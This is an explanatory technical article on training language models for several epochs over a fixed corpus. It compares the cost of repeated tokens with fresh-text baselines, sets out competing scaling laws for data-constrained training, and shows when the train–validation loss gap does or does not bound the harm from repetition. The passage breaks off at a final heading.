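# Telling memorisation from generalisation in language models trained for several epochs on a fixed corpus

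## What repeated training is and what could go wrong

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a large collection of text, the corpus, and in the simplest case the network processes each passage once. When the corpus is small for the amount of training they want, they run through it again, four or five times in some projects and dozens in others. Researchers call this multi-epoch training. The model's scores may then depend partly on how closely it has fitted the corpus, and not just on what it has learned about the language.

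### Prediction, loss and held-out text

Training starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the list of possible tokens, often tens of thousands of them. At each position in a text, the model takes the preceding tokens as input and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program then computes the loss at that position, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 3.00 when p is one in twenty. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text.

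Over a text of T tokens, the loss is the average:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

The unit is the nat per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would score ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats, and Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, note that untrained models under modern set-ups begin close to such an even spread. Training brings the loss down from there, but on new text it cannot reach zero. A widely used formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, has a term for this. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set it out, the loss of a model with N parameters after D training tokens is roughly

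L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to real runs. The second term is the price of a model that is too small, and the third is the price of too little data. E is a floor, and it exists because the words before a given word rarely settle what that word will be.

The floor E holds only for unseen text. If the model has stored a passage, the earlier words do determine the next one, and the loss on that passage can drop far below E. Low loss on training text is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything general, so researchers set aside some text, called validation text, before training. Many also keep a separate test text for the final measurement, because choosing the best of many settings by validation loss starts to fit that choice to the validation text. *The Pile* (2021), a public collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text,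 follows the usual arrangement, reserving a random 0.1% of the data for validation and another 0.1% for testing. Training loss and validation loss use the same formula on the two kinds of text, and the train–validation gap is validation loss minus training loss.

Papers report loss in nats per token, as perplexity, or in bits per byte. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so a loss of 3.00 nats per token is a perplexity of e^3.00 = 20.1. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among twenty tokens. Dividing the same loss by ln 2 gives 4.33 bits per token, and multiplying that by the number of tokens per byte of text gives bits per byte. *The Pile* reports 0.29335 tokens per byte (about 3.4 bytes per token) for the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, so the loss is 1.27 bits per byte.

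The same conversions are useful for small differences, since many effects of repetition are small. If the loss rises from 3.00 to 3.03 nats, perplexity rises from 20.1 to 20.7 and bits per byte from 1.270 to 1.282. An increase of 0.01 nats therefore raises perplexity by about one per cent, and an increase of 0.01 bits per byte corresponds to about 0.024 nats with this tokenizer.

Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though many papers recommend it as a measure that does not. They scored untrained models on the same English text with two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, and the scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte. This does not affect comparisons between runs that share a tokenizer and a validation text, because such runs have the same number of tokens per byte and all three units rank them in the same order.

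### Epochs, and why developers repeat text

An epoch, or pass, is one complete run through the training corpus. If the corpus has U unique tokens and the model trains for R epochs, it processes D = R × U tokens in total, including repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) illustrates the difference between U and D with a thousand-word article read ten times, which takes ten thousand words of reading but still uses only one article.

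At R = 1 every text should be new to the model, but a single epoch does not guarantee this, because web collections contain duplicates and some mixtures deliberately repeat their better parts. The composition table in *The Pile*, for example, shows that one small component is seen twice during one full epoch of the whole dataset.

Developers sometimes repeat training data because there is no more text. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a 125-million-parameter model for South African languages. Afrikaans accounts for about 2.5 billion training tokens, 65% of the total, which leaves about 1.3 billion for all the other languages. The developers trained the model for five epochs.

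High-quality text can also be scarce at large scale, even when raw text is plentiful. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) trains Loopie, a pair of models with up to 20 billion parameters, on four passes over a filtered set of about 570 billion high-quality web tokens, for a total of 2.28 trillion training tokens. It reports that the team's earlier work had suggested this can beat a single pass over a larger corpus of lower average quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) similarly found that repeating the best text more often in a data mixture gave better results than filtering out the worst text and treating the rest alike.

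Both cases arise because computation is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by a factor of 1.03 a year, while the computation developers use for pre-training grows by a factor of 4. Over four years, that would mean 13% more text and 256 times the computation. If the trend holds, developers will have computing power left over when the new text runs out, and the simplest way to use it is another pass over the text they already have.

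Academic groups repeat text because a small standard corpus is easy to download, takes little computation to process and allows comparison with earlier work. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, limits teams to a corpus of 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. It also limits the total text a model sees in training, counting repeats, to ten times those amounts, which usually means about ten epochs. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that entries using more computation tended to score higher in the 2024 contest, so without a limit well-funded teams could gain an advantage by running more epochs. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, worked under similar constraints outside any competition. They ran 62 experiments on consumer-grade graphics cards, and their main runs passed about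 14 times over WikiText-103, a Wikipedia corpus of about 117 million tokens by their count.

### Three questions inside "is it memorising?"

A sceptical reader of such a study will ask whether the models are just memorising. Memorising can mean at least three things, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

Memorisation here means that a model predicts a passage better because that passage was in its training data. This matters for privacy and copyright regardless of the model's loss. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text word for word when they are larger and when the text is repeated more often in the data.

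Training on repeated text may lead to a higher validation loss than training on new text would have. Measuring this requires a fresh-text run, which trains the same model with the same recipe and the same number of training tokens but uses each token only once. The effect of repetition on validation loss is the loss of the repeated run minus that of the fresh-text run.

The ranking question is whether a design that beats another after repeated training would still beat it if both had trained on fresh text. The answer affects what researchers conclude, because most studies on small corpora are meant to compare designs rather than to reach a low loss for its own sake.

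A model can memorise a great deal without visible harm to its validation loss. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of various sizes on WikiText-103 and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token of a training text was right, stopping at the first epoch in which validation perplexity rose. Larger models generally guessed a higher share of tokens correctly before that point. This measure overstates memorisation because it also counts tokens that any competent model would guess. An earlier study, *The Secret Sharer* (2018), avoids this problem by using random material that no model could guess from general knowledge. It similarly reports that networks memorise such data long before they reach their best validation loss.

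Repeated training can also make a model generalise worse even if nobody can get it to reproduce a single training passage. Ten passes over 100 million tokens expose a model to fewer names, topics and turns of phrase than one pass over a billion, and that alone may raise its validation loss. The increase depends heavily on the number of passes. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass helps nearly as much as fresh text, and that later passes help less.

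The average amount by which repetition raises loss does not show whether it changes the ranking of two designs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that design A would reach a loss of 3.00 nats on fresh text and design B 3.02. If repetition adds 0.05 to both, they end at 3.05 and 3.07, and A is still better by 0.02. If it adds 0.05 to A but only 0.01 to B, they end at 3.05 and 3.03, so the ranking is reversed even though the average increase is smaller.

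Diffusion language models learn by restoring text that the training program has partly corrupted, whereas standard models learn by predicting the next token. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites findings that diffusion models withstand repeated data markedly better. Which of the two performs better could therefore depend on whether they are trained on fresh text or for many epochs on the same text.

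### Why stored text does not flatter validation loss

Repetition mostly makes validation loss look worse, though people often suspect it makes the loss look too good. If a model held only a perfect copy of its training corpus, the copy would not help it predict a validation text that shares no passages with the corpus, because none of the stored continuations would be right.

Repeated training could even make the model worse at predicting new text. Suppose the training corpus contains the words "the delegates met in Vienna", and after many passes the model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.99 in that context. If a validation text says "the delegates met in Geneva", and the probability of "Geneva" has fallen from 0.05 to 0.001, the loss on that token has risen from 3.0 nats to 6.9. Enough cases like this produce overfitting, in which further training lowers training loss but raises validation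 loss. Kim and colleagues observed overfitting in a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, where validation loss improved with more epochs up to a point and then rose.

The exception is when a validation passage also occurs in the training text. Stored wording then lowers the loss on that passage, and every further pass can lower it more. Random splitting does not prevent this, because the same news story or licence notice may appear in many documents. *The Pile* warns that some documents may occur on both sides of the split even after deduplication. Chai and Xiong went further and deleted every stretch of training text that exactly matched a stretch of test text, but a copy with one altered word would still get through.

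With a clean split between training and validation data, the danger is that repetition makes validation loss higher than it should be, and by different amounts for different models.

### Four training settings, and the usual defences

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the parameters. Learning-rate decay reduces this rate on a schedule towards the end of a run, which by itself usually lowers the loss.

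Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal signals at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to depend on any one of them. Xue, Fu and colleagues tested several common remedies for the harm from repeated data in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, and found that dropout reduced it while most of the others did little.

Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero throughout training, which discourages a very close fit to the training data. Its strength can change which model performs better. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of text and found that, with standard settings, one with 1.4 billion parameters had a worse validation loss than one with 600 million. When they retuned the training settings for each size, with weight decay up to about thirty times the usual value, the larger model had the lower loss.

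A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different losses, so a difference in loss between two designs means little unless it is larger than the spread between seeds.

Researchers who train for many epochs commonly defend their results in three ways, and Ternovtsii and Bilak use all three in a single passage. Their study compares several schemes for routing each token to a few of the many small sub-networks, or "experts", inside a model. They point out that the train–validation gap is small at the end of training and that validation loss was still falling when the runs stopped. They also argue that their claim is comparative and that the models trained on identical data, so any effect of memorisation should be equal across models and cancel out in a paired comparison,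 which measures the difference in loss between two of them.

A researcher can also repeat the experiment, either with a single epoch of fresh text, so that every token is new, or on a different corpus, with or without repetition. Ternovtsii and Bilak repeated theirs on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, over which their models made about 6.5 passes. They had not done a truly single-epoch replication, which they wrote would strengthen their result.

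## Measuring the cost of repetition against fresh text

The most direct way to find out what repetition does to a model is to compare the repeated run with a fresh-text run of the same length, D = R × U tokens. The experimenter also keeps the batch size, the number of updates and the learning-rate schedule the same, so any difference in validation loss larger than seed noise comes from the repetition:

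cost of repetition = L(N, U, R) − L(N, D, 1)

Here L(N, U, R) is the validation loss of a model with N parameters after R epochs over U unique tokens.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) compares two training runs of an 8.7-billion-parameter model, one with four passes over 44 billion tokens of web text and the other with a single pass over 178 billion. The repeated run finished with a validation loss 0.5% higher. The smaller dataset was a subset of the larger one, which kept differences in text quality from affecting the result. The paper also explains why earlier evidence from Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, had not settled the effect of repetition. Galactica's validation loss fell throughout its 4.25 epochs of training, but its developers had no fresh-text run for comparison, so nobody could tell how much lower the loss would have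 been without repetition.

### One run, two baselines

Another comparison is between a repeated run and a single epoch over the same U tokens. It measures something different, but the two comparisons are easy to confuse because both involve "one epoch".

Chai and Xiong's sweeps include a case with all three losses. They trained a model of about 59 million parameters, not counting embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), on text from CommonCrawl, a public crawl of the web. One epoch over 1 billion tokens gave a loss of 1.1343 bits per byte, four epochs over the same tokens gave 1.0668, and one epoch over 4 billion fresh tokens gave 1.0605. Training for four epochs instead of one therefore lowered the loss by 0.0675, but left it 0.0063 higher than training on 4 billion fresh tokens.

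For a model of about 1 billion parameters on the same data, the gain over one epoch is 0.0905 and the shortfall against fresh text is 0.0238. The larger model gains more from repetition but also falls further short of training on fresh text. Anyone claiming that large models handle repeated data well or badly therefore has to state whether the baseline is one epoch or fresh text.

A developer who has run out of text cares about how much the model gains from training beyond one epoch. Someone who doubts a published result because the models saw their corpus fourteen times needs the fresh-text baseline to judge what the models would have done without the repetition.

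Chai and Xiong also express the comparison in tokens. They find the amount of fresh text, U_eq, on which a single epoch would reach the same loss as the repeated run, and define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If η is 1, repeated tokens helped as much as new ones, and if it is 0, they didn't help at all. η is an average over all the repeated tokens in the run, so if it falls as R increases, the tokens in the last epoch helped less than that average.

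Estimates of η are unreliable when the difference in loss is small. In one long run, a 59-million-parameter model trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens reached 1.0308 bits per byte, against 1.0296 for one epoch on 50 billion. The difference of 0.0012 is smaller than the 0.002 that Chai and Xiong treat as measurable, yet it corresponds to η = 0.85. Moving the repeated run's loss by up to 0.002 in either direction gives η between 0.63 and 1.12, because the loss curve is so flat at that budget that a tiny change in loss is equivalent to billions of tokens. One can be confident that repeating the data barely raised the loss compared with using fresh text, but not whether the repeated tokens were worth two thirds as much as fresh ones or just as much.

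### The cost across 175 runs

A single pair of runs measures the effect of repetition for only one model and one corpus. Chai and Xiong's main experiment covers five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million non-embedding parameters. They trained each size with seven budgets, from 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and at each budget they used 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. Of the 175 runs, 35 use fresh text and 140 repeat their data. Runs with the same model size and budget share their recipe, schedule and number of steps, and differ only in the text. Each epoch presents the same tokens in a new random order.

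For two-epoch runs, η was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every budget. These are the least precise values on the grid because the costs used to calculate them are close to the 0.002 threshold. How fast later epochs lost value depended on the budget. At 5 training tokens per parameter, η fell from about 0.9 in two-epoch runs to zero or below in eight-epoch runs, while at 300 tokens per parameter it fell only to about 0.65. Model size made little difference at a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

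Chai and Xiong summarise this with a critical epoch count, R_c, the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here N excludes embedding parameters. The measured values range from 4.0 to 5.3 epochs for budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter, from 6.9 to 8.3 at 100, and from 10.0 to 11.8 at 300. Because D includes repeated tokens, D/N rises with every pass over a fixed corpus, so the formula has to be solved for R. With 100 million non-embedding parameters and 500 million unique tokens, D/N is 5R, and solving the formula gives an R of about six epochs.

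The direct cost follows an even simpler rule. Chai and Xiong found that it depends on one combination of the counts:

z = (R − 1) × N_total / U

cost ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

N_total includes the embeddings, and z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the model roughly doubles the cost, and doubling the corpus roughly halves it. The formula accounts for 96% of the variation in log cost among the 113 repeated runs whose cost was large enough to measure. Counting embeddings matters at this scale because they make up 53% of the smallest model and 15% of the largest. When Chai and Xiong left them out, the costs of small and large models no longer fell on one line.

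For example, a model with 100 million total parameters trained for four epochs on 500 million unique tokens has z = 3 × 100/500 = 0.6. Repetition then adds 0.0203 × 0.6^1.07, or about 0.012, bits per byte compared with fresh text. The last column of the table converts this increase to perplexity for the GPT-2 tokenizer.

| Epochs | Training tokens | z | Cost, bits per byte | Increase in perplexity |
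|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 billion | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 2 billion | 0.6 | 0.012 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 4 billion | 1.4 | 0.029 | 7% |
| 16 | 8 billion | 3.0 | 0.066 | 17% |

The baseline changes from row to row. The 4-epoch model is compared with a model trained on 2 billion fresh tokens, and the 16-epoch model with one trained on 8 billion. The gap in loss can therefore grow while the repeated-text model is still improving, if the fresh-text model improves faster. A growing gap does not show that the repeated-text model's own loss has started to rise.

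If the experimenter fixes the training budget D instead of the corpus, more epochs also mean fewer unique tokens, and z grows as R × (R − 1). Going from 4 to 16 epochs then multiplies z by 20, compared with 5 for a fixed corpus. Two studies of "the effect of 16 epochs" can therefore find effects of very different sizes without contradicting each other.

### Discounting repeated tokens or adding a penalty

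Few researchers can afford a grid like this, and those who are short of text cannot run the fresh baseline, which needs R times as much text as they have. They rely instead on scaling laws, formulas that other people have fitted to runs where fresh text was available. The two families of scaling law in use treat repeated tokens differently.

Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a discount in 2023, after training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Suppose that each further pass over a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. If the second pass is worth 1 − δ of a fresh one, the third is worth (1 − δ)², and so on, and the values of all the passes add up to a geometric series. Muennighoff and colleagues approximated its sum by

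D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

and put this "effective data" D′ into the Chinchilla formula in place of D. For small R the exponential is nearly a straight line and D′ is close to D. For large R the bracket approaches 1 and D′ levels off. The constant R* sets how fast that happens, and their fit gave a value of about 15. With 500 million unique tokens, four epochs then count as 1.86 billion fresh tokens (out of 2 billion processed) and sixteen epochs as 5.2 billion (out of 8 billion). No number of epochs counts for more than 8 billion. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), which adopts the formula to compare diffusion models with standard ones, writes this ceiling as (1 + R*) × U.

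With R* = 15, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones at about 25 epochs, whatever the model or corpus. Chai and Xiong measured that drop at 4 to 12 epochs. Part of the difference probably comes from the training recipe, because when Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own runs, they got an R* of 7.8 with ordinary weight decay and 14.0 with strong weight decay.

The form of the law causes a deeper problem than the value of the constant. A repeated token counts for zero at worst, so D′ can only grow with R, and the predicted loss can never exceed that of a single epoch over the same corpus. Chai and Xiong could match 80 repeated runs to a measured one-epoch run on the same number of unique tokens, and 21 of the 80 ended with a higher loss, in the worst case by 3.21 bits per byte. Muennighoff and colleagues state that their formula leaves out such cases and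 underestimates the loss of failing runs, such as some with 44 epochs. They expected that suitable regularisation, such as weight decay or a smaller model, could prevent the harm. Leaving these cases out is reasonable for someone planning a run, who would avoid a failing configuration anyway, but it makes the formula less useful for measuring how much damage repetition did in a run that has already happened.

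Lovelace and colleagues add a penalty instead. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters (embeddings included) on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, for up to 16 epochs. First they fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs alone. With that fit they predicted the loss each repeated run would have reached if all its tokens had been new, and then they studied the shortfall. The shortfall is an estimate of the cost of repetition, with a fitted curve standing in for the fresh-text run. It grew with the number of epochs and the size of the model and shrank as the corpus grew, and the simplest law they fitted to it is

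L = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law with every token counted at full value. The last term is the penalty, with P ≈ 0.023 nats in their standard set-up. Apart from the exponent, this is Chai and Xiong's z. On runs with repeated data, the law with the penalty accounts for 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the discount formula.

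The penalty law fits better for two reasons. First, its data term keeps falling with every pass while the penalty keeps growing, so the predicted loss can fall and then rise, as it does in real runs. Second, the penalty depends directly on model size. For 16 epochs over 500 million tokens, the penalty is 0.07 nats with 100 million parameters and 0.35 nats with 500 million, whereas the discount on tokens is the same for both models. Muennighoff and colleagues also discounted parameters in excess of what the corpus can support, but when Lovelace and colleagues fitted that version to their own runs, the constant governing this second discount was so large that it had almost no effect.

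Chai and Xiong's grid shows that a discount law fits poorly when it has to cover heavy repetition. Fitted to all 175 runs, the law has a typical error of 13%, compared with 3% for a law with a penalty in z. To match the steep rise in loss at 16 epochs, the fit makes loss extremely sensitive to the amount of data, with an exponent β of 1.04 instead of the 0.19 obtained from the one-epoch runs alone. The fitted law is then inaccurate for fresh text too. For the smallest model at the smallest budget, it predicts a loss of 1.79 bits per byte without repetition, but the measured loss is 1.28.

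Lovelace and colleagues also tested the laws' predictions on new runs, which is a stronger test than fitting existing ones. For a fixed computing budget and number of unique tokens, they trained a model with the size and epoch count that each law predicted to be best. With 250 million unique tokens, the plain Chinchilla law led to a 280-million-parameter model trained for 12 epochs, which reached a perplexity of 25.3. The discount law led to 500 million parameters and 7 epochs, with a perplexity of 23.9, and the penalty law led to 700 million parameters and 5 epochs, with a perplexity of 22.9. The penalty law also gave the best results in the two comparisons with 500 million unique tokens. These tests used the most flexible form of the penalty, with four fitted constants.

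The value of the exponent on R − 1 in that flexible form remains unsettled. Lovelace and colleagues obtained 1.68 on their own runs, which would mean that each further epoch does more damage than the one before. The same fit gave 1.04 on the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, and the exponent in Chai and Xiong's formula is 1.07, both of which make the growth nearly linear. The choice of form can change a single prediction considerably. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for 8 epochs on 200 million unique tokens, the one-constant law gives a penalty of 0.20 nats and the four-constant law gives 0.135.

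### The baseline behind the 2023 law

The two laws also led to opposite advice about spending extra computation on a fixed corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended adding epochs somewhat faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer epochs, and traced the disagreement to the fresh-text baseline.

The 2023 law's discount for repetition depends on the values of the Chinchilla constants. Muennighoff and colleagues took these from a fit to another group's published runs, which used the same web corpus, C4, but different code and text processing. Lovelace and colleagues checked the constants against the 29 single-epoch runs in the 2023 data, which involve no repetition, so the Chinchilla law should hold. The constants accounted for 71% of the variation, compared with 98.9% for constants fitted to the 29 runs themselves.

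The error in the baseline had distorted the estimated effect of repetition. Adding the two discounts raised the explained share of variation across all runs from 0.445 to 0.791 with the borrowed constants, but only from 0.861 to 0.931 with the corrected ones. The discount on excess parameters, which had shifted the recommendation towards small models, disappeared in the new fit, and the recommendation reversed.

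This problem does not affect the measured result for the 8.7-billion-parameter model, which compares two real runs and needs no formula. Chai and Xiong ran into the same weakness. They saw no consistent trend with tokens per parameter when they calculated the value of repeated tokens from a law fitted to all their runs, but the trend was clear when they read the value off measured one-epoch curves. A fitted baseline that is wrong by a few thousandths of a bit per byte can hide or create an effect of that size. Measuring the baseline with a run on fresh text takes a lot of compute, but it avoids this source of error.

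### Whether larger corpora tolerate more passes

The 2023 formula uses the same R* for every corpus, which implies that a billion tokens can be repeated as many times as a trillion. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) argues against this, with a proof for a much simpler kind of model and a check on language models.

The simple model is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs and learns the weights from noisy examples. Yan and colleagues define the effective reuse rate as the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for one pass over it to match R passes over the original. In Chai and Xiong's notation, this rate is U_eq/U, or 1 + η × (R − 1).

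In the main case, the argument rests on two sources of error. The first is noise in the U examples, which leaves an error in the weights proportional to 1/U however many times the model trains on them. The second is the training procedure. At the best constant learning rate, R passes (RU steps) leave an error proportional to log(RU)/(RU), which after one pass is larger than 1/U by a factor of about log U. Further passes reduce this second error, and each is worth about as much as new data until only the error from noise remains. More passes then bring no improvement. The reuse rate therefore starts out equal to R and levels off at a value proportional to log U.

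For inputs whose frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the ceiling provably grows as a power of U, which is faster than logarithmic growth. In a simulation of this case, the measured exponent was 0.279, compared with a theoretical value of 2/7, or about 0.286.

To test this on language models, Yan and colleagues trained a model with 331 million parameters (117 million excluding embeddings) for 100 epochs on each of five corpora, containing 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 2 billion tokens. They compared the results with one pass over 200 billion fresh tokens and recorded the epoch at which the reuse rate for each corpus fell below three quarters of R. This saturation point followed 0.80 × log U + 5.21, where U is the corpus size in billions of tokens, which gives about five passes for a billion tokens. With natural logarithms, doubling the corpus adds roughly half a pass. These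 runs used a constant learning rate, to match the theory. When the team repeated the analysis on four of the corpora with a learning rate that decayed at the end, the saturation point for a billion tokens was almost the same (5.25), but it rose about three times as steeply with corpus size.

These numbers agree reasonably well with Chai and Xiong's. A reuse rate of three quarters of R at 5.2 epochs means that a repeated token is worth, on average, 0.69 of a fresh one. For that model and corpus, the formula for R_c gives a little over seven epochs for the fall to one half.

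The interpretation is less certain, because Yan and colleagues enlarged the corpus without changing the model. The number of unique tokens per parameter therefore rose with corpus size, and their experiment cannot separate the two effects. Chai and Xiong varied both corpus size and model size. In their data, the tolerance for repetition depends on tokens per parameter and hardly changes with model size, which implies that making the corpus and the model ten times larger leaves the tolerable number of passes about the same. The title of Yan and colleagues' paper then holds for a given model, but it does not imply that the largest models can safely repeat their very large corpora more often. The logarithm in Yan and colleagues' theory also depends on the constant learning rate. They show that with a suitably decaying rate, one pass comes within a constant factor of the best possible error,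 and they leave open how the ceiling then varies with corpus size.

### How far the numbers carry

The studies agree more on which quantities matter than on the constants. For the model in the table above (100 million parameters, 500 million unique tokens), Lovelace and colleagues' one-constant law gives a cost of 0.014 nats at four epochs and 0.069 at sixteen. Chai and Xiong's formula, converted to nats, gives about twice as much, 0.028 and 0.155. The conversion is approximate because the tokenizers differ, but the training recipes differ more. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay and mostly trained with Muon, a recent optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates). Lovelace and colleagues used moderate weight decay and the more common AdamW. Both choices affect the cost, and strong weight decay alone reduced P by about 70%.

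Switching to a similar corpus mattered far less. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated all their runs on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value, P changed by 5%. But both corpora are English web text, and Chai and Xiong found that repetition does more harm with computer code than with prose.

The single variable z is also less universal than the main grid suggests. In another set of runs, on a mixture of seven text sources, Chai and Xiong found that repetition harmed a model ten times larger only about a third as much at the same z. The formula also assumes that the developer repeats the whole corpus and spreads the passes out. It overstates the harm about fourfold when only part of the training text repeats. When the training program replays each portion of the corpus several times in a row, the loss can be up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than with the same tokens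 in separate epochs.

Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use, and most configurations on Chai and Xiong's grid have a single seed. The 8.7-billion-parameter pair from 2023 offers a rough test of extrapolation, at 24 times the size of the largest model on the grid. For its z of 0.59, the formula predicts a difference of 0.012 bits per byte, or about 0.027 nats. The measured difference was 0.5%, or 0.010 to 0.015 nats if the loss was between 2 and 3 nats. The prediction is therefore about twice the measured difference, but both are small.

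Extrapolation to small corpora was much less accurate. Chai and Xiong fitted another law, which combines a discount with a penalty, to runs with at least 1 billion unique tokens, then applied it to a 45-million-parameter model with 50 million unique tokens. The law predicted that loss would be 0.37 bits per byte lower after 12 epochs than after one. In the runs on CommonCrawl text, it was 0.19 higher.

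## The gap between training and validation loss

Researchers who cannot do a training run on fresh text can still calculate the train–validation gap, which requires only the finished model's loss on training and validation text. The usual argument is that if the gap is small, the model predicts new text almost as well as text it was trained on ten times, so repetition cannot have done much harm. A little algebra shows when this argument is sound.

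### What the gap contains

Let L_val and L_train be the losses of the repeated-run model on validation and training text, and let L_fresh be the validation loss of the matching fresh-text run. Then

gap = L_val − L_train = (L_val − L_fresh) + (L_fresh − L_train)

because the two L_fresh terms cancel. The first bracket is the cost of repetition. The second is positive when the repeated-run model predicts the text it has read R times better than the fresh-text model predicts text it has never read. As long as the second bracket is not negative, the gap is at least as large as the cost. A gap of 0.02 nats would then guarantee that repetition raised perplexity by no more than about 2%. The condition for this guarantee is

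L_train ≤ L_fresh

The gap between training and validation loss can be larger or smaller than the increase in validation loss caused by repeating text. As a hypothetical example, suppose a run on fresh text would reach a validation loss of 3.00 nats. If a model trained on repeated text finishes at 2.95 on its training text and 3.03 on validation text, the gap is 0.08 and repetition raised validation loss by 0.03, so the gap is an upper bound on the increase. If the model instead finishes at 3.09 and 3.10, the gap is only 0.01, even though repetition raised validation loss by 0.10.

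The condition holds only if familiarity with the repeated text lowers the loss by at least as much as the missing variety raises it. The repeated model has the advantage of being tested on text it has seen, but the fresh-text model was trained on R times as much different text and may be better at predicting English. Nobody can check the condition from the repeated run alone, because it includes L_fresh. A researcher who knew L_fresh could calculate the effect of repetition directly and would not need the gap.

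Even when the condition holds, the gap is only an upper limit on the damage from repetition and can be far larger than that damage. A model trained for a single epoch has no damage from repetition, yet it can still have a gap because it has read its training text once. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured this in a 100-million-parameter model that read FineWeb without repeats. They froze the model at several points in training and compared its loss on text it had read earlier with its loss on unseen text. The loss was lower on the earlier text, and the difference was largest for text the model had read about 150 million tokens before.

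### Replaying the corpus piece by piece

Chai and Xiong ran an experiment in which the condition fails. They trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on 1 billion unique tokens of CommonCrawl text, split into shards, and varied only the order in which the models read them. In the default order, the model went through the whole corpus and then started again. A second version also reshuffled the shards every epoch, which changed the loss on held-out text by less than 0.01 bits per byte. In the third, the model read each shard R times in a row and never returned to it. Model size, unique tokens and epochs were the same in all three, so the formulas in the previous section predict the same loss for each.

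With the default order, the 511-million-parameter model had a gap of 0.10 bits per byte after eight epochs. The formula for the cost of repetition gives about 0.08 for this run, and extending the model's one-epoch loss curve to 8 billion tokens gives about 0.05. Both estimates are smaller than the gap, as they should be if the gap is an upper bound on the cost of repetition.

When the same model read each shard eight times in a row, the gap shrank to 0.005 while the loss on held-out text rose. The largest rise in any configuration was the 0.46 bits per byte mentioned in the previous section.

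Other runs in the same paper confirm that repeating data can raise the loss by more than 0.005. In the default order, eight epochs gave this model a loss of 0.993, whereas a single pass over 4 billion fresh tokens gave 0.979. The proper baseline, a single pass over 8 billion fresh tokens, should give an even lower loss, so repetition raised the loss by more than 0.014. Consecutive replay raised it further but produced a smaller gap between training and validation loss, so choosing the order with the smaller gap would have given the worse model.

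Forgetting is the likely explanation, although Chai and Xiong do not offer one. In the default order, the model reads every text within the last billion tokens of training. With consecutive replay, it last reads the average text about 4 billion tokens before training ends. Zuo and colleagues found that most of a model's advantage on familiar text disappeared between 1 and 5 billion tokens after the model read it, and the decline looked the same whether they froze the model after 20 billion tokens or after 500 billion. If the 511-million-parameter model forgot at a similar rate, most of its training text had become nearly as unfamiliar as the validation text, and L_train rose towards L_val.

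The two experiments differ enough to leave some doubt. The model in the forgetting study was about a fifth of the size and was trained on each text once instead of eight times, at a constant learning rate. Zuo and colleagues expect larger models to forget more slowly, but they tested only one size.

Few developers deliberately replay shards in a row, and the experiment does not show that the condition usually fails. Forgetting could still shrink the gap in more ordinary training, for example if a developer repeats a small, high-quality collection early on and then moves to other text, or uses a corpus so large that the model forgets much of it before the next epoch. Zuo and colleagues report a case of the second kind, with 4 billion tokens between repetitions of the same text. Validation loss fell as fast as it did in training on fresh text but stayed at a higher level, which they attribute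 to the smaller variety of text. In such a run, the gap could be small even though validation loss was higher than it would have been with fresh text.

### The gap under ordinary epochs

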